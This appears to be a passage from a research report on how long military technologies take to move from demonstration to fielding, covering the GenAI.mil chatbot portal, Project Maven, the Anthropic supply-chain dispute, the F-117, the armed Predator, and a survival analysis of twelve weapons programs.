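### GenAI.mil

The military's early chatbots were small experiments. The Air Force Research Laboratory opened one, NIPRGPT, in June 2024. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, mostly through "homebrew, bespoke models" (Harper, 2026).

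GenAI.mil first offered Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

Published user counts are hard to compare. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the 1.5 million as daily users. That was probably the number who had ever used the platform, because Mazol said in September that 1.7 million people had used it and about half a million did so nearly every day.

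Mazol's total may have been out of date. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users*, had reported nearly the same number on July 2. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a Pentagon official's one-week count that exceeded Mazol's total for the site's whole existence. Both counts could be accurate if Mazol's dated from the summer.

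About three million people have access, so half a million daily users would be roughly 17 percent of them. Accounts are easy to open, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of how much the military depends on AI. The table lists access, regular use, and changes in how people work separately.

| Measure | Maven Smart System | GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Every combatant command; all authorized Marines since October 2026 | About 3 million people |
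| People using it | About 50,000 in January 2026, more than 100,000 by September | 1.7 million had used it by September 2026 |
| Frequent use | No published figure | About 500,000 nearly every day |
| Changes in work | About 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 in exercises; Maven has replaced several older systems | Staff have built 100,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks for them, and have used the site for reports to Congress |

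The last row is the best measure of adoption, but there is little evidence for it. Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Replacing old systems is a deeper change than opening an account, because a staff cannot easily go back. For GenAI.mil, the number of agents does not show how many people still use them or how much time they save. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force* (Collins, 2026) describes a Pentagon team that is helping the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps streamline their work. The team's work could eventually provide better evidence.

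The chatbots on GenAI.mil mainly help with office work, but a language model also played a part in the Iran war. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Maven, which American forces used widely in the war, had integrated Anthropic's Claude. Officials credited the strikes to Maven as a whole, so Claude's contribution is unclear. The former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war, though he thought Stanley's public demonstration of Maven made it easy to conclude that it was.

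### What slows software down

The Pentagon keeps unclassified, secret and top-secret work on separate networks, so a chatbot on the unclassified network cannot access a secret war plan. Mazol said the department intended to put the most capable commercial models on the secret and top-secret networks too. That requires secure computers. According to Mazol, the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data center, and it has asked Congress to fund its own data centers.

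An official then has to accept the security risk and authorize the software to run. Feinberg's order moved this responsibility for Maven from the satellite-imagery agency to the Pentagon's research office. A change of supplier or a major update can require further security checks.

The software also needs data. Before Maven, Army teams that coordinated artillery and air strikes could not easily get satellite images. A new model needs labelled examples, and the government needs the right to reuse them when it retrains the model.

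Ordinary software gives the same output for the same input, so testers can check it against known answers. An image model can fail on a snowy day after passing in summer, so testers have to measure how often it errs across many conditions. Its accuracy can also decline in the field if the enemy buys new vehicles or repaints old ones. Engineers call this drift and usually address it by retraining the model and testing it again.

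In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the Pentagon's rules for buying software cover these problems. They invented two programs, one that recommends targets from images, radar and intercepted signals, and another that plans fuel-saving flight routes without machine learning. They followed both through the documents that a program office must write before development begins. In five areas, they rated the guidance for the targeting program as explicit, partial or absent.

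| Area | Rating | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents that an office may overlook |
| Data | Partial | Where training data came from, how good the labels must be, and what the supplier must hand over for retraining |
| Security and tracing | Partial | How to link a fielded version to the data and model that produced it |
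| Maintenance | Partial | How to detect drift, and when to retrain |
| Human oversight | Partial | What reviewers should check before approving the system |

The same rules were generally adequate for the flight planner in the areas compared, which suggests that the gaps come from AI rather than from software buying in general. The tracing gap could be serious. After a mistaken strike, the program office might be unable to tell whether someone had hacked the software or corrupted the training data, or whether the model had made an error on its own.

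The study tested documents on imaginary programs, and one analyst assigned all the ratings, so it cannot show how often real programs run into trouble. Lugo and Davis also caution that their findings may apply less to GenAI.mil, where the Pentagon buys access to finished commercial products. Maven's history suggests that a good team can work around incomplete rules, because the soldiers who noticed the weather problem could take it straight to the developers. A unit that only receives an account may have no developers to contact.

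Contracts add a further delay. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed managers at AI companies. They generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its procurement process, but preferred quick, flexible contracts, much like the arrangement XVIII Airborne Corps used for Maven.

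### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon also depends on AI companies after buying their models. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. In early 2026, while Claude was part of Maven, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a supplier out of defense work.

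Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had used two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling stood as of mid-November.

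The government's concern has some basis, because an AI company can often update or withdraw a model that it runs for a customer, whereas a manufacturer cannot change an artillery shell after delivering it. Google's withdrawal in 2018 had already shown that a supplier's objections could interrupt a military AI project. But Anthropic stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon could have declined to buy on those terms without labelling the company a security risk.

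Maven's user count doubled between January and September despite the dispute. The dispute could still cause delays inside the system, because replacing a model means testing the new one on the tasks that staff had built around the old one. GenAI.mil's three suppliers give the Pentagon alternatives, but switching between them would still take work.

### How long it took

Maven's first models had no separate public demonstration, so the closest substitute for a demonstration date is their first use, in December 2017. This makes the lag from demonstration to first use about zero. Measured from the start of the project, the lag was about eight months.

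| Milestone | Date | Years from project start | Years from first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use in operations | December 2017 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Program of record at the satellite-imagery agency | 2023 | About 6 | About 5.5 |
| Contract covering five combatant commands | May 2024 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Order to make the Maven Smart System a program of record | March 2026 | 8.9 | 8.2 |

Each figure in the third column would be about five years longer if counted from 2012, when a neural network decisively beat older methods in a major image recognition contest. The six and a half years between first use and the five-command contract overstate how long the same product took to spread, because the 2017 models only labelled video. The targeting system took about three to four years from the first Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2020 to reach both acknowledged use in air strikes and the five-command contract.

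With chatbots, the delay came before the military bought them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Air Force laboratory's experiment followed about a year and a half later, and GenAI.mil opened three years after ChatGPT. GenAI.mil then reached about 1.5 million users in only six months, because they already had computers and many had probably used a chatbot at home. Staff who work mainly on classified networks are still waiting for the same service.

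## Stealth aircraft and the armed Predator

Maven and the chatbots spread partly because they could run on computers the military already owned. Weapons that need new hardware occasionally reach the field quickly too. The F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, became operational in October 1983, less than six years after its demonstrator first flew. The Predator drone first fired a missile in combat in October 2001, seven and a half months after its first live missile test. Both cases were chosen because they were fielded quickly, but they show what can shorten the lag.

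### Hiding an aircraft from radar

A radar detects an aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the reflections. The returning signal weakens with the fourth power of the distance, because the waves spread out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back. Halving an aircraft's reflection therefore shortens the radar's detection range by only 16 percent. To cut that range to a tenth, say from 200 kilometers to 20, engineers have to make the reflection 10,000 times weaker.

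The F-117's surface consists of flat panels angled to reflect most radar waves away from the radar, and a coating absorbs much of the rest. Turbine blades reflect radar strongly, so the designers buried the engines in the body behind screens. Engineers at Lockheed, the manufacturer, chose flat panels over curves because the software they used to predict reflections could calculate in only two dimensions. The resulting aircraft was slow and unsuited to air combat, and it had to attack at night.

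### From Have Blue to the F-117

*Assessment of Accelerated Acquisition of Defense Programs* (Van Atta, Kneece and Lippitz, 2016) traces the stealth aircraft project to 1974, when a Pentagon official, Chuck Myers, suggested to DARPA an attack aircraft that radar could barely detect. DARPA paid for design studies and chose Lockheed to build a demonstrator, Have Blue. The Air Force saw little value in the idea and agreed to support the work only after the Pentagon's research chief, Malcolm Currie, promised that the money would not come from existing programs such as the F-16 fighter.

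Have Blue first flew on December 1, 1977. Ponder's *December 1st is an historic day for "stealth" fighters* lists Have Blue's three aims: to confirm in flight that the aircraft was as hard to detect as the engineers had predicted, to fly acceptably, and to show that their models worked for an aircraft in the air. Lockheed's two prototypes both crashed, one in May 1978 and the other about 13 months later, but by then the tests had met all three aims.

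In late 1978, before the tests had finished, the Pentagon hired Lockheed to develop the F-117. It skipped the usual prototype stage and aimed to have an operational aircraft in four years. The first F-117 flew on June 18, 1981. The 37th Fighter Wing's *History and Lineage of the F-117A Stealth Fighter Organizations* (1991) and Air Combat Command's *F-117A Nighthawk (Retired)* date its operational capability to October 1983. Van Atta and colleagues found no formal declaration of operational capability, but agree that the first group had the aircraft in 1983. Reaching that point took almost five years instead of the planned four, a slip ratio of 1.2.

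The F-117 was still immature when it entered service. By 1990 its mission reliability had improved by 48 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990). In its first combat, in Panama in December 1989, the plan changed at the last minute and one of the two pilots dropped his bomb 325 yards off target. The 1991 Gulf War, 13 years after Have Blue's first flight, was a much better test. F-117s flew about 1,300 combat missions against Iraq's air defenses without a loss.

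### Why the F-117 was quick

The F-117 was built only to bomb well-defended targets at night, so Lockheed could limit the new technology to stealth and borrow most of the rest. It adapted the F-16's flight controls and the F/A-18's engines, and took the navigation system from the B-52 bomber and an ejection seat already used in several other aircraft. Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed team, said that proven parts gave him the confidence to start production during development. The Airborne Laser program also set its fielding date early, but had to invent the laser, the optics and the devices for steadying the beam at the same time.

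The Air Force planned to buy 75 F-117s and bought 59, for $6.56 billion, or about $111 million each including development and construction. Each aircraft left the factory slightly different from the others, and Lockheed later fitted improvements to the older ones. That would have been much harder with hundreds of aircraft spread across many bases.

The program also had a powerful sponsor. William Perry, who succeeded Currie in 1977, chaired a review every two months and made the decisions himself. He told the program manager to report bureaucratic delays to him, then dealt with them personally. Defense Secretary Harold Brown agreed that the pace should depend on the technology, not the budget.

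Secrecy helped Perry keep the program's purpose and funding stable, because few people knew enough to challenge them. He still had to win over small groups of lawmakers with special clearance. Secrecy also made training harder, since pilots could train only at night until the Air Force acknowledged the aircraft in November 1988. The F-117 has a single seat, so new pilots made their first flight in it alone and in the dark.

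The F-117 had all these advantages, so its success doesn't show which mattered most. The stealth ship Sea Shadow offers a partial comparison. Lockheed began it in 1978, also in secret, with DARPA money and Perry's backing. It performed very well in tests, but the Navy's leaders saw it as a challenge to their existing ships and ended the work. Secrecy, a strong sponsor and successful tests were not enough without a service willing to adopt the ship.

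### The unarmed Predator

The Predator began as a reconnaissance drone. General Atomics enlarged an existing drone, the Gnat 750, and the first Predator flew on July 3, 1994. The Pentagon ran the project as an Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration, the same kind of trial with troops that the Active Denial System later went through.

The Predator was flying over Bosnia within about a year of its first flight. Commanders there needed video of the ground, which the drone could provide without risking a pilot. The Air Force formed its first Predator squadron in July 1995, before it had written a formal requirement for the aircraft.

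This speed left work for later. Early tests found problems with reliability and pilot training. The Predator became a standard major program in 2006 without much of the usual paperwork, and officials had finished only 15 of the 57 normally required documents by the program's completion in 2010.

The Global Hawk, a larger reconnaissance drone, went through the same kind of trial at about the same time and reached Afghanistan in November 2001. Earlier that year, the Air Force had decided that later versions should carry several types of sensor at once, which required a much larger aircraft. The target price was $10 million per aircraft, but by 2009 the price was nearly $100 million. The Predator changed too, but mostly through the addition of existing equipment to the same airframe.

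### From a laser to a missile

During the 1999 Kosovo war, controllers could see a target on the Predator's video but struggled to describe it over the radio to the pilots sent to bomb it. The Air Force gave its Big Safari office three weeks to fit the drone with a laser that could mark targets for other aircraft. Big Safari modifies special-purpose aircraft and is exempt from most procurement rules. According to *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011), the office flew a successful test a day before the deadline, although the drone's landing gear then collapsed and damaged the laser. On June 2, the day before Serbia agreed to peace terms, a Predator marked a building for an A-10 attack aircraft to bomb.

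Air Combat Command then removed the lasers and put them in storage because they were not an official requirement. They were still as useful as they had been in May, but the war was over and no program was paying for them.

General John Jumper, the new head of the command, was furious when he found out. On June 21, 2000, he told Big Safari to plan for arming the Predator with the Hellfire, an Army missile that helicopters fired at tanks. Two other candidates, a small guided bomb and a miniature cruise missile, were newer, but neither was due in production for at least six years. The Hellfire weighed only 100 pounds, the Army had thousands of them, and Navy helicopters already fired it using the same laser that Big Safari had put on the Predator.

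Arming the Predator still took some engineering. General Atomics strengthened the wings, and the team reduced the force needed to release the missile from 600 pounds to about 235, because a normal launch might have torn a wing off. The engineers also had to adapt the missile, which helicopters fired from below 2,000 feet, for launch from 15,000 feet.

On July 13, 2000, Thomas Cassidy, the president of General Atomics, told Jumper that he could arm the Predator in two months. Air Force officers presented a slower plan the same day that allowed nine months. The first live shot came on February 21, 2001, about seven months later. That was within the Air Force's schedule, but it gave Cassidy's estimate a slip ratio of about 3.6.

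Legal reviews stopped the work for about 11 of the 32 weeks. Congressional leaders had to approve the project as a new start, and the Pentagon had to decide whether an armed drone counted as a ground-launched cruise missile, which a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union banned. Until it decided, the team could not attach a missile to a complete Predator, so the engineers took the wings off, propped them on sawhorses and tested the wiring.

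### The sudden demand

The White House had been looking for a way to kill Osama bin Laden since al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998. In September 2000 unarmed Predators twice filmed a man who analysts believed was bin Laden. The second time, no submarine was in position to fire a cruise missile at him. A drone that carried its own missile would solve that problem.

In July 2001 the White House told the military and the CIA to have armed Predators ready by September 1. They were not quite ready on September 4, and officials were still divided over whether the CIA could legally use them. Three days after the attacks of September 11, three armed Predators were in Uzbekistan. On October 7, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, one fired a Hellfire missile at a compound where the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, had gone. The missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men the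 Americans believed were his bodyguards.

Most of the engineering on the armed Predator was finished before the September 11 attacks, so the attacks did not speed it up much. They removed the doubt about whether anyone would use the weapon. Without them, the aircraft might have waited for a decision, much as the laser had waited in storage.

The October shot counts as first deployment rather than fielding, because a team led by Big Safari flew the drone for the CIA, from a control station in the parking lot of the agency's headquarters. The regular Air Force crew on duty over Afghanistan that night had an unarmed Predator. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force changed the aircraft's designation in 2002 to reflect its new roles, so armed Predators may have reached regular squadrons around then. The program's official report says the required number of aircraft and other equipment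 was not available until March 2009. The lag to fielding was therefore probably at least a year.

### Where the clock starts

Both cases look slower when counted from the first idea.

| System and end point | Clock starts at | Years |
|---|---|---|
| F-117, operational in October 1983 | Myers's suggestion, 1974 | About 9 |
| | Have Blue's first flight, December 1977 | 5.9 |
| | Start of full development, late 1978 | About 4.9 |
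| Armed Predator, first combat shot in October 2001 | First attempts to arm remote-controlled aircraft, First World War | More than 80 |
| | Predator's first flight, July 1994 | 7.3 |
| | House of Representatives proposal to test weapons on drones, 1996 | About 5 |
| | Jumper's order, June 2000 | 1.3 |
| | First live missile shot, February 2001 | 0.6 |

The F-117 is the more impressive case because Lockheed still had to design, build and test a combat aircraft after demonstrating Have Blue, which carried no weapons. When the Predator fired its first live Hellfire, the drone had been flying for more than six years and the missile had already been used in combat. The seven and a half months the armed Predator then took to reach combat were the last step of a long process, much like Ukraine's success in putting an old guidance method on cheap drones.

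For the same reason, the Predator is a poor comparison for Dark Eagle, whose 2011 demonstration tested a glide body with no launcher, production line or program behind it. Counting from the Predator's first flight in 1994, its lag to combat use would be about half of Dark Eagle's 15 years.

### The failures that stayed secret

Van Atta and colleagues reviewed about 330 weapon programs since 1975 and identified 18 as accelerated. They found none between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, but noted that some classified programs, which are hard to document, may have qualified. The F-117 was operational for five years before the Air Force admitted it existed.

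A successful secret weapon usually becomes public when its owner needs to use it widely, but a failed one may never become public. Some failures did, including Sea Shadow and two stealth drone projects. The Pentagon cancelled plans for a classified long-range stealth drone in the 1990s because it would have cost too much. It then tried a cheaper one, Dark Star, and cancelled that in 1999 after flight-test failures and budget overruns.

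A secret program that fails is easier to hide if it ends early, while it is still small. By 1990 the F-117 wing had 2,500 military personnel and 1,000 civilians, and a program of that size would be difficult to keep secret forever. The Have Blue demonstrators were two small aircraft, and the Air Force buried the wreckage of both at its test site in Nevada. If the project had ended there, the public might never have heard of it. The failures missing from the public record are probably mostly demonstrators that never led to a weapon, and a count of secret programs that leaves them out will make secret development look faster and more reliable than it was.

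## The lags compared

Five of the 12 technologies have been fielded, with a median lag of 5.9 years between demonstration and fielding. The F-117 took 5.9 years, and the armed Predator probably took about 1.4. Including the seven technologies that are cancelled or unfinished raises the estimated median to about 15 years.

### Twelve technologies

The table covers each technology through December 5, 2026. A plus sign marks a technology that no unit is known to have yet, so its lag is still growing.

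| Technology | Demonstration | First deployment | Fielding | Fielding at scale | Lag in years | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian self-guiding drones | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 | About 1 | Fielded |
| Armed Predator | Feb. 2001 | Oct. 2001 | 2002 | By March 2009 | 1.4 | Fielded |
| F-117 | Dec. 1977 | Oct. 1983 | Oct. 1983 | By 1990 | 5.9 | Fielded |
| Project Maven | Dec. 2017 | Dec. 2017 | Feb. 2024 | May 2024 | 6.2 | Fielded |
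| Dark Eagle | Nov. 2011 | July 2025 | Nov. 2026 | None | 15.0 | Fielded |
| Short-notice satellite launch | Sept. 2023 | None | None | None | 3.2+ | Open |
| MQ-25 carrier drone | June 2021 | None | None | None | 5.5+ | Open |
| Electric lasers against drones | Late 2013 | 2014 | None | None | 13.0+ | Open |
| Naval railgun | Dec. 2010 | None | None | None | 16.0+ | Cancelled 2021, may return |
| Airborne Laser | Feb. 2010 | None | None | None | 16.8+ | Cancelled 2011 |
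| Active Denial System | Jan. 2007 | None | None | None | 19.9+ | Withdrawn 2010 |
| Uncrewed ground combat vehicles | Oct. 2005 | None | None | None | 21.2+ | Latest program cancelled 2025 |

Several dates are judgment calls. The railgun and the ground vehicles have never publicly done their main job, so their lags start from the nearest substitutes, the Navy's record laboratory shot for the railgun and DARPA's second desert race for the vehicles. The F-117's lag starts from Have Blue, which carried no weapons, and Dark Eagle's starts from a glider that had no launcher.

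Dark Eagle's fielding date is the date of General Lozano's statement, not of the battery's activation. Sweitzer (2025), in *Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon System Battery activates on Joint Base Lewis-McChord*, reports that the Army activated the battery on December 12, 2025, but three months later it was still waiting for its first operational missiles. The lack of operational missiles also makes it generous to count an exercise in Australia, which Military Machine dates to July 2025, as the first deployment. DOT&E reports that the Army plans two more batteries by fiscal 2028, and their arrival would count as fielding at scale.

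Nobody has published the date a unit first had a complete version of Maven. The table uses the month an official acknowledged that Maven had helped choose targets for air strikes, so the true lag may be shorter. For the Predator, the table uses the middle of 2002, the year the Air Force gave the drone a new designation. Using its official "required assets" date in 2009 instead would make the lag 8.1 years. The Ukrainian figure is approximate because the date of the first successful test is not public.

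Each technology has one row, even if several programs worked on it. The table uses the American program wherever there is one, so it omits Russian and Chinese hypersonic missiles, Iron Beam and DragonFire. It also omits GenAI.mil, because the Pentagon bought finished office software, and Collaborative Combat Aircraft, because none is publicly known to have fought beside a crewed fighter yet, even in a test.

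### Including the technologies that never arrived

The median of 5.9 years covers only the technologies that were fielded. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, the standard way to include the others, starts with all the technologies unfielded. At each fielding date, it multiplies the unfielded share by (1 − number fielded / number still waiting). It stops counting a technology as waiting once that technology's record ends.

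The estimated share of technologies still unfielded falls to 1 − 1/12, or 0.917, when Ukraine fields its drones after about a year. The Predator, one of the 11 remaining, follows at 1.4 years and lowers the share to 0.917 × (1 − 1/11), or 0.833. Short-notice launch and the MQ-25 then leave the count because their records cover only 3.2 and 5.5 years. The F-117, one of the eight remaining, lowers the share to 0.833 × (1 − 1/8), or 0.729, at 5.9 years. Maven lowers it to 0.625. Electric lasers leave the count at 13 years, and Dark Eagle, one of the five remaining, lowers the share to 0.5.

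An estimated 83 percent of the technologies had therefore not been fielded after 5 years, 63 percent after 10, and 50 percent after both 15 and 20. Dark Eagle's time of 15 years and two days is rounded to 15 years. The 20-year figure depends on the ground vehicles alone, because no other record is that long.

These figures could be far off by chance alone. The usual formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 33 to 92 percent for the 10-year share, which does not account for the cases having been hand-picked.

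Cancelled technologies stay in this calculation until December 2026, since no unit has received them. *Acquisition Cycle Time*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) (Tate 2016), likewise follows a technology past the end of a program. It treats the Marine Corps's successive attempts to buy a fast amphibious troop carrier as one effort that began in 1995 and would deliver nothing before 2025.

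An analyst could instead treat each cancelled program as if observation had stopped on the day it was cancelled. This lowers the estimated share still unfielded after 15 years from 50 to 28 percent, because the programs removed early are mostly failures. The method assumes that a cancelled program would have had the same chance of reaching the field as those still under way. That is wrong for the Airborne Laser, which Gates stopped because it could not reach its targets from a safe distance.

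Leaving cancelled technologies in causes a smaller error. The calculation treats them as if they may still arrive, but the Airborne Laser program was cancelled and its aircraft scrapped. Some of the remaining 50 percent should probably be counted as never reaching the field.

The next table repeats the calculation under other choices.

| Version | Median of fielded cases | Unfielded after 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
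|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 5.9 | 83% | 63% | 50% | 50% |
| Cancelled programs leave when cancelled | 5.9 | 83% | 56% | 28% | No cases left |
| Clock starts when officials launched the work | 4.9 | 74% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Without the F-117 and the Predator | 6.2 | 90% | 77% | 62% | 62% |
| Without the railgun and ground vehicles | 5.9 | 80% | 53% | 36% | No cases left |
| With GenAI.mil, counted from ChatGPT's release | 4.5 | 77% | 58% | 46% | 46% |

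For the third row, the lag starts with the order, contract or program that began the work, such as the Pentagon's June 2018 decision on the hypersonic glider or its December 2002 instruction on short-notice launch. The Active Denial System and the Ukrainian drones keep their original dates because neither has a clear official start. Dark Eagle's lag shrinks to 8.4 years, while the lag for short-notice launch grows from 3 years to 24. The long-run share hardly changes, because a technology that no unit has remains unfielded whatever its start date.

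The versions agree most closely on the share of technologies still unfielded after 5 years, which ranges from 74 to 90 percent. The 10-year share ranges from 53 to 77 percent, and the 15-year share from 28 to 62 percent. The 15-year range is so wide mainly because the versions treat a few failures differently.

### How long other weapon programs took

Studies of ordinary programs have far more data and less selection bias. Tate found a median of about eight years from program start to initial capability across about 100 American programs and parts of programs, with no trend since the late 1980s. *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (Dwyer, 2020) found a median of 6.6 years across more than 200 programs going back to the 1960s. *Recent Improvements in Acquisition Speed to Initial Operational Capability* (Antón, 2026) found a median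 of 7.5 years across 128 programs, half of which took between 4.9 and 9.8 years.

These medians are well below GAO's average of just over 12 years, which covers only the current portfolio and includes unfinished programs. Antón and Dwyer also start counting late, at milestone B or C, when a program enters full development or production.

Researchers disagree about whether programs have slowed down. In *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules*, a 1990 RAND report, Drezner and Smith concluded that the time to design and develop weapons had apparently lengthened, although it varied widely within each decade. Dwyer found no trend among completed programs over almost 60 years. Tate found that the costliest programs had been taking longer, which may explain why so many officials believe that all programs have slowed down.

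Antón reports a large recent improvement. Programs started since 2010 took an average of 5.1 years to reach initial capability, compared with 8.1 years for earlier ones. But he left out programs that had not yet reached it, which makes the recent group look faster than it is. His data end in April 2025, so a program started in January 2018 was counted only if it reached initial capability in a little over seven years, while one started in 1990 had 35 years to do so. Antón also warns that the recent programs are few and may be less complex. Some of the improvement may be real, but it is impossible to tell how much from his comparison.

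The estimate that best fits the hyped technologies comes from a 2011 Army review that Tate cites. It advised the Army to expect 8 to 14 years between deciding that it needed a revolutionary weapon, such as a stealth aircraft, and starting production, even if it did everything right. For systems that use only proven technology but still need new components, the range was 6 to 11 years. By these estimates, the F-117 was exceptionally fast, and Dark Eagle, at 8.4 years from the Pentagon's decision, was ordinary.

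Dark Eagle's other 6.6 years passed before any program existed. The three studies with medians of 6.6 to 8 years leave out this kind of wait, as well as technologies that never got a program. Their medians are therefore a reasonable guide to how long a weapon takes to reach the field once a service has committed to it, but they underestimate the lag from demonstration.

### How often the military adopts a demonstrated technology

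*Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, Larriva and Tennyson, 2001), a study that DARPA paid for, gives a rough idea of how many projects get as far as a program. It followed all 18 efforts the agency began in fiscal 1991. Twelve of them, or 67 percent, "transitioned", meaning that a military user took over the result. Richardson and colleagues had expected 18 to 25 percent, based on the record of commercial products.

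Nine of the 18 were consortia with industry or projects designed from the start to put a technology into use, and seven of those succeeded, as did five of the other nine (56 percent). Richardson and colleagues also counted a technology as transitioned once a major development program adopted it, whether or not the resulting weapon was ever fielded. By that definition, a glider that passed from a laboratory to the Dark Eagle program in 2018 would have counted as transitioned eight years before any battery was ready.

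Reviewers later found the transition rate hard to establish. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) could not give a reliable figure for 150 programs that DARPA completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014, because the agency defined and assessed transition inconsistently. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes a project labeled "follow-on development" that GAO classified as a failure to transition because its funding had ended. For a separate Pentagon fund for innovative projects, GAO found that half of 44 completed projects had reached a program or another military user.

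Even an accurate rate would be weak evidence about fielding. GAO found in another review that most of the Pentagon's transition programs stop tracking a project once they hand it over. DARPA (1997) included the stealth ship Sea Shadow among its transitions to the Navy, although the Navy had ended the work without adopting the ship.

The rates of 50 to 67 percent are therefore better read as the share of projects that find a next sponsor. The share that reaches a unit must be lower, since some of those sponsors later cancel the projects. Five of the 12 technologies in the lag table (42 percent) reached the field, but that sample is too small and selective to confirm the DARPA figures.

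### Why some technologies arrived sooner

Urgent demand is the most popular explanation for speed, and it fits the Ukrainian drones and the last months of the armed Predator. In both cases the main parts already worked. Electric lasers do not fit, because urgent need did not make the Stryker laser reliable or bring Iron Beam into regular use. By April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026), American officers had asked to send Dark Eagle to the Middle East for possible use against Iran, yet the Army did not declare the battery complete until November. The F-117 reached the field in under six years without a war. Demand can remove hesitation and paperwork, but it cannot quickly fix technical problems such as a faulty booster or dust in a laser.

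The need for a new vehicle or ship could explain the delays to the railgun, for which the Navy had too few suitable ships, and to strong naval lasers, which need more power than current destroyers can spare. The quickest technologies used drones that were already flying, and Maven needed only computers. The F-117 doesn't fit this pattern, because it was itself a new aircraft. Dark Eagle took 15 years even though, as Forces News notes, its launcher rides on a modified Army trailer behind an existing type of truck. The Stryker laser also had a vehicle ready. Waiting for a ship can add decades to a program, but a truck-mounted weapon may take just as long for other reasons.

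A cheaper rival explains cancellations better than delays. Ordinary naval guns could fire the railgun's projectile, and a cheap drone could destroy the Army's ground robot. But almost every weapon has a cheaper rival, and it is easy to single one out after a program has ended. Dark Eagle survived at about $41 million a missile, and Ukraine kept buying guidance kits even though fiber-optic drones solved much of the same problem. The Active Denial System was cheap for a directed-energy weapon, but commanders rejected it because of how it might look.

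Commercial supply helped with small drones, chatbots and the two rockets that carried the Victus satellites. It helped much less with electric lasers, even though they have drawn on powerful commercial fiber lasers since the 2000s. The F-117 had little commercial help but used parts from other military aircraft, and the Predator used an Army missile. Short lags therefore went with proven parts more consistently than with commercial ones.

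Antón found the same pattern. The 17 programs that skipped development and began at milestone C took 3.5 years on average to reach initial capability. Those that began at milestone B took 8.7 years if they started before 2010 and 5.6 if they started later. Dwyer found a similar gap, but noted that programs starting at milestone C are often upgrades or variants of existing systems. Such programs are easier as well as more mature, so the gap overstates how much waiting for the technology to mature would shorten the program for a new kind of weapon.

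The shortage of test ranges mainly affects hypersonic missiles, and it explains only part of their lag. Technical faults, not a lack of range time, spoiled Dark Eagle's two planned launches in 2023 and the Airborne Laser's later shots in 2010. Still, frequent testing seems to help. Ukrainian units could try a new guidance kit within weeks and Maven's developers had a 90-day cycle, while the American glider that flew in 2011 did not fly again until 2014.

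Funding explains less of the difference in speed than railgun supporters suggest. Dwyer found that programs begun while the defense budget was rising took 9.6 months longer on average than those begun while it was falling, a difference that could be due to chance. Programs started under strong central oversight by the Pentagon were faster, which fits William Perry's personal control of the F-117.

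The combination of proven parts and a buyer committed early best fits the differences in lag. The F-117 and the armed Predator had both. The railgun, the Airborne Laser and electric lasers lacked mature parts, while the Active Denial System and Sea Shadow worked but had no committed buyer. GAO's review of ten DARPA projects supports the role of an early buyer. It found that military or commercial demand was one of the two most important factors in a successful handover, and that this demand was generally evident when a project began.

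The MQ-25 does not fit the pairing. It had a committed buyer from 2018 and a test aircraft that could refuel a fighter in 2021, but it is still years from service because Boeing struggled to build the Navy's version. Maven is a different kind of exception, because soldiers used its early models even though they were immature. Those models were usable because an analyst can tolerate a false alarm, whereas a missile cannot fly if its launcher is faulty.

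With 12 cases and at least five possible causes, more than one combination of causes would fit the cases about equally well. McNicol's *Program Duration, Funding Climate, and Acquisition Policy* (2020), written for IDA, used a larger sample, but its statistical model accounted for only about 26 percent of the variation in how long programs took, even with measures of each program's original schedule and later changes to it.

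## How accurate military technology forecasts have been

A long lag does less harm if planners expect it. Estimates of the share of long-range technology forecasts that proved correct range from 14 to 76 percent, partly because researchers counted different things as correct. The weapons projects described above typically took more than twice as long as officials and contractors promised, and several never delivered.

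### Forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020

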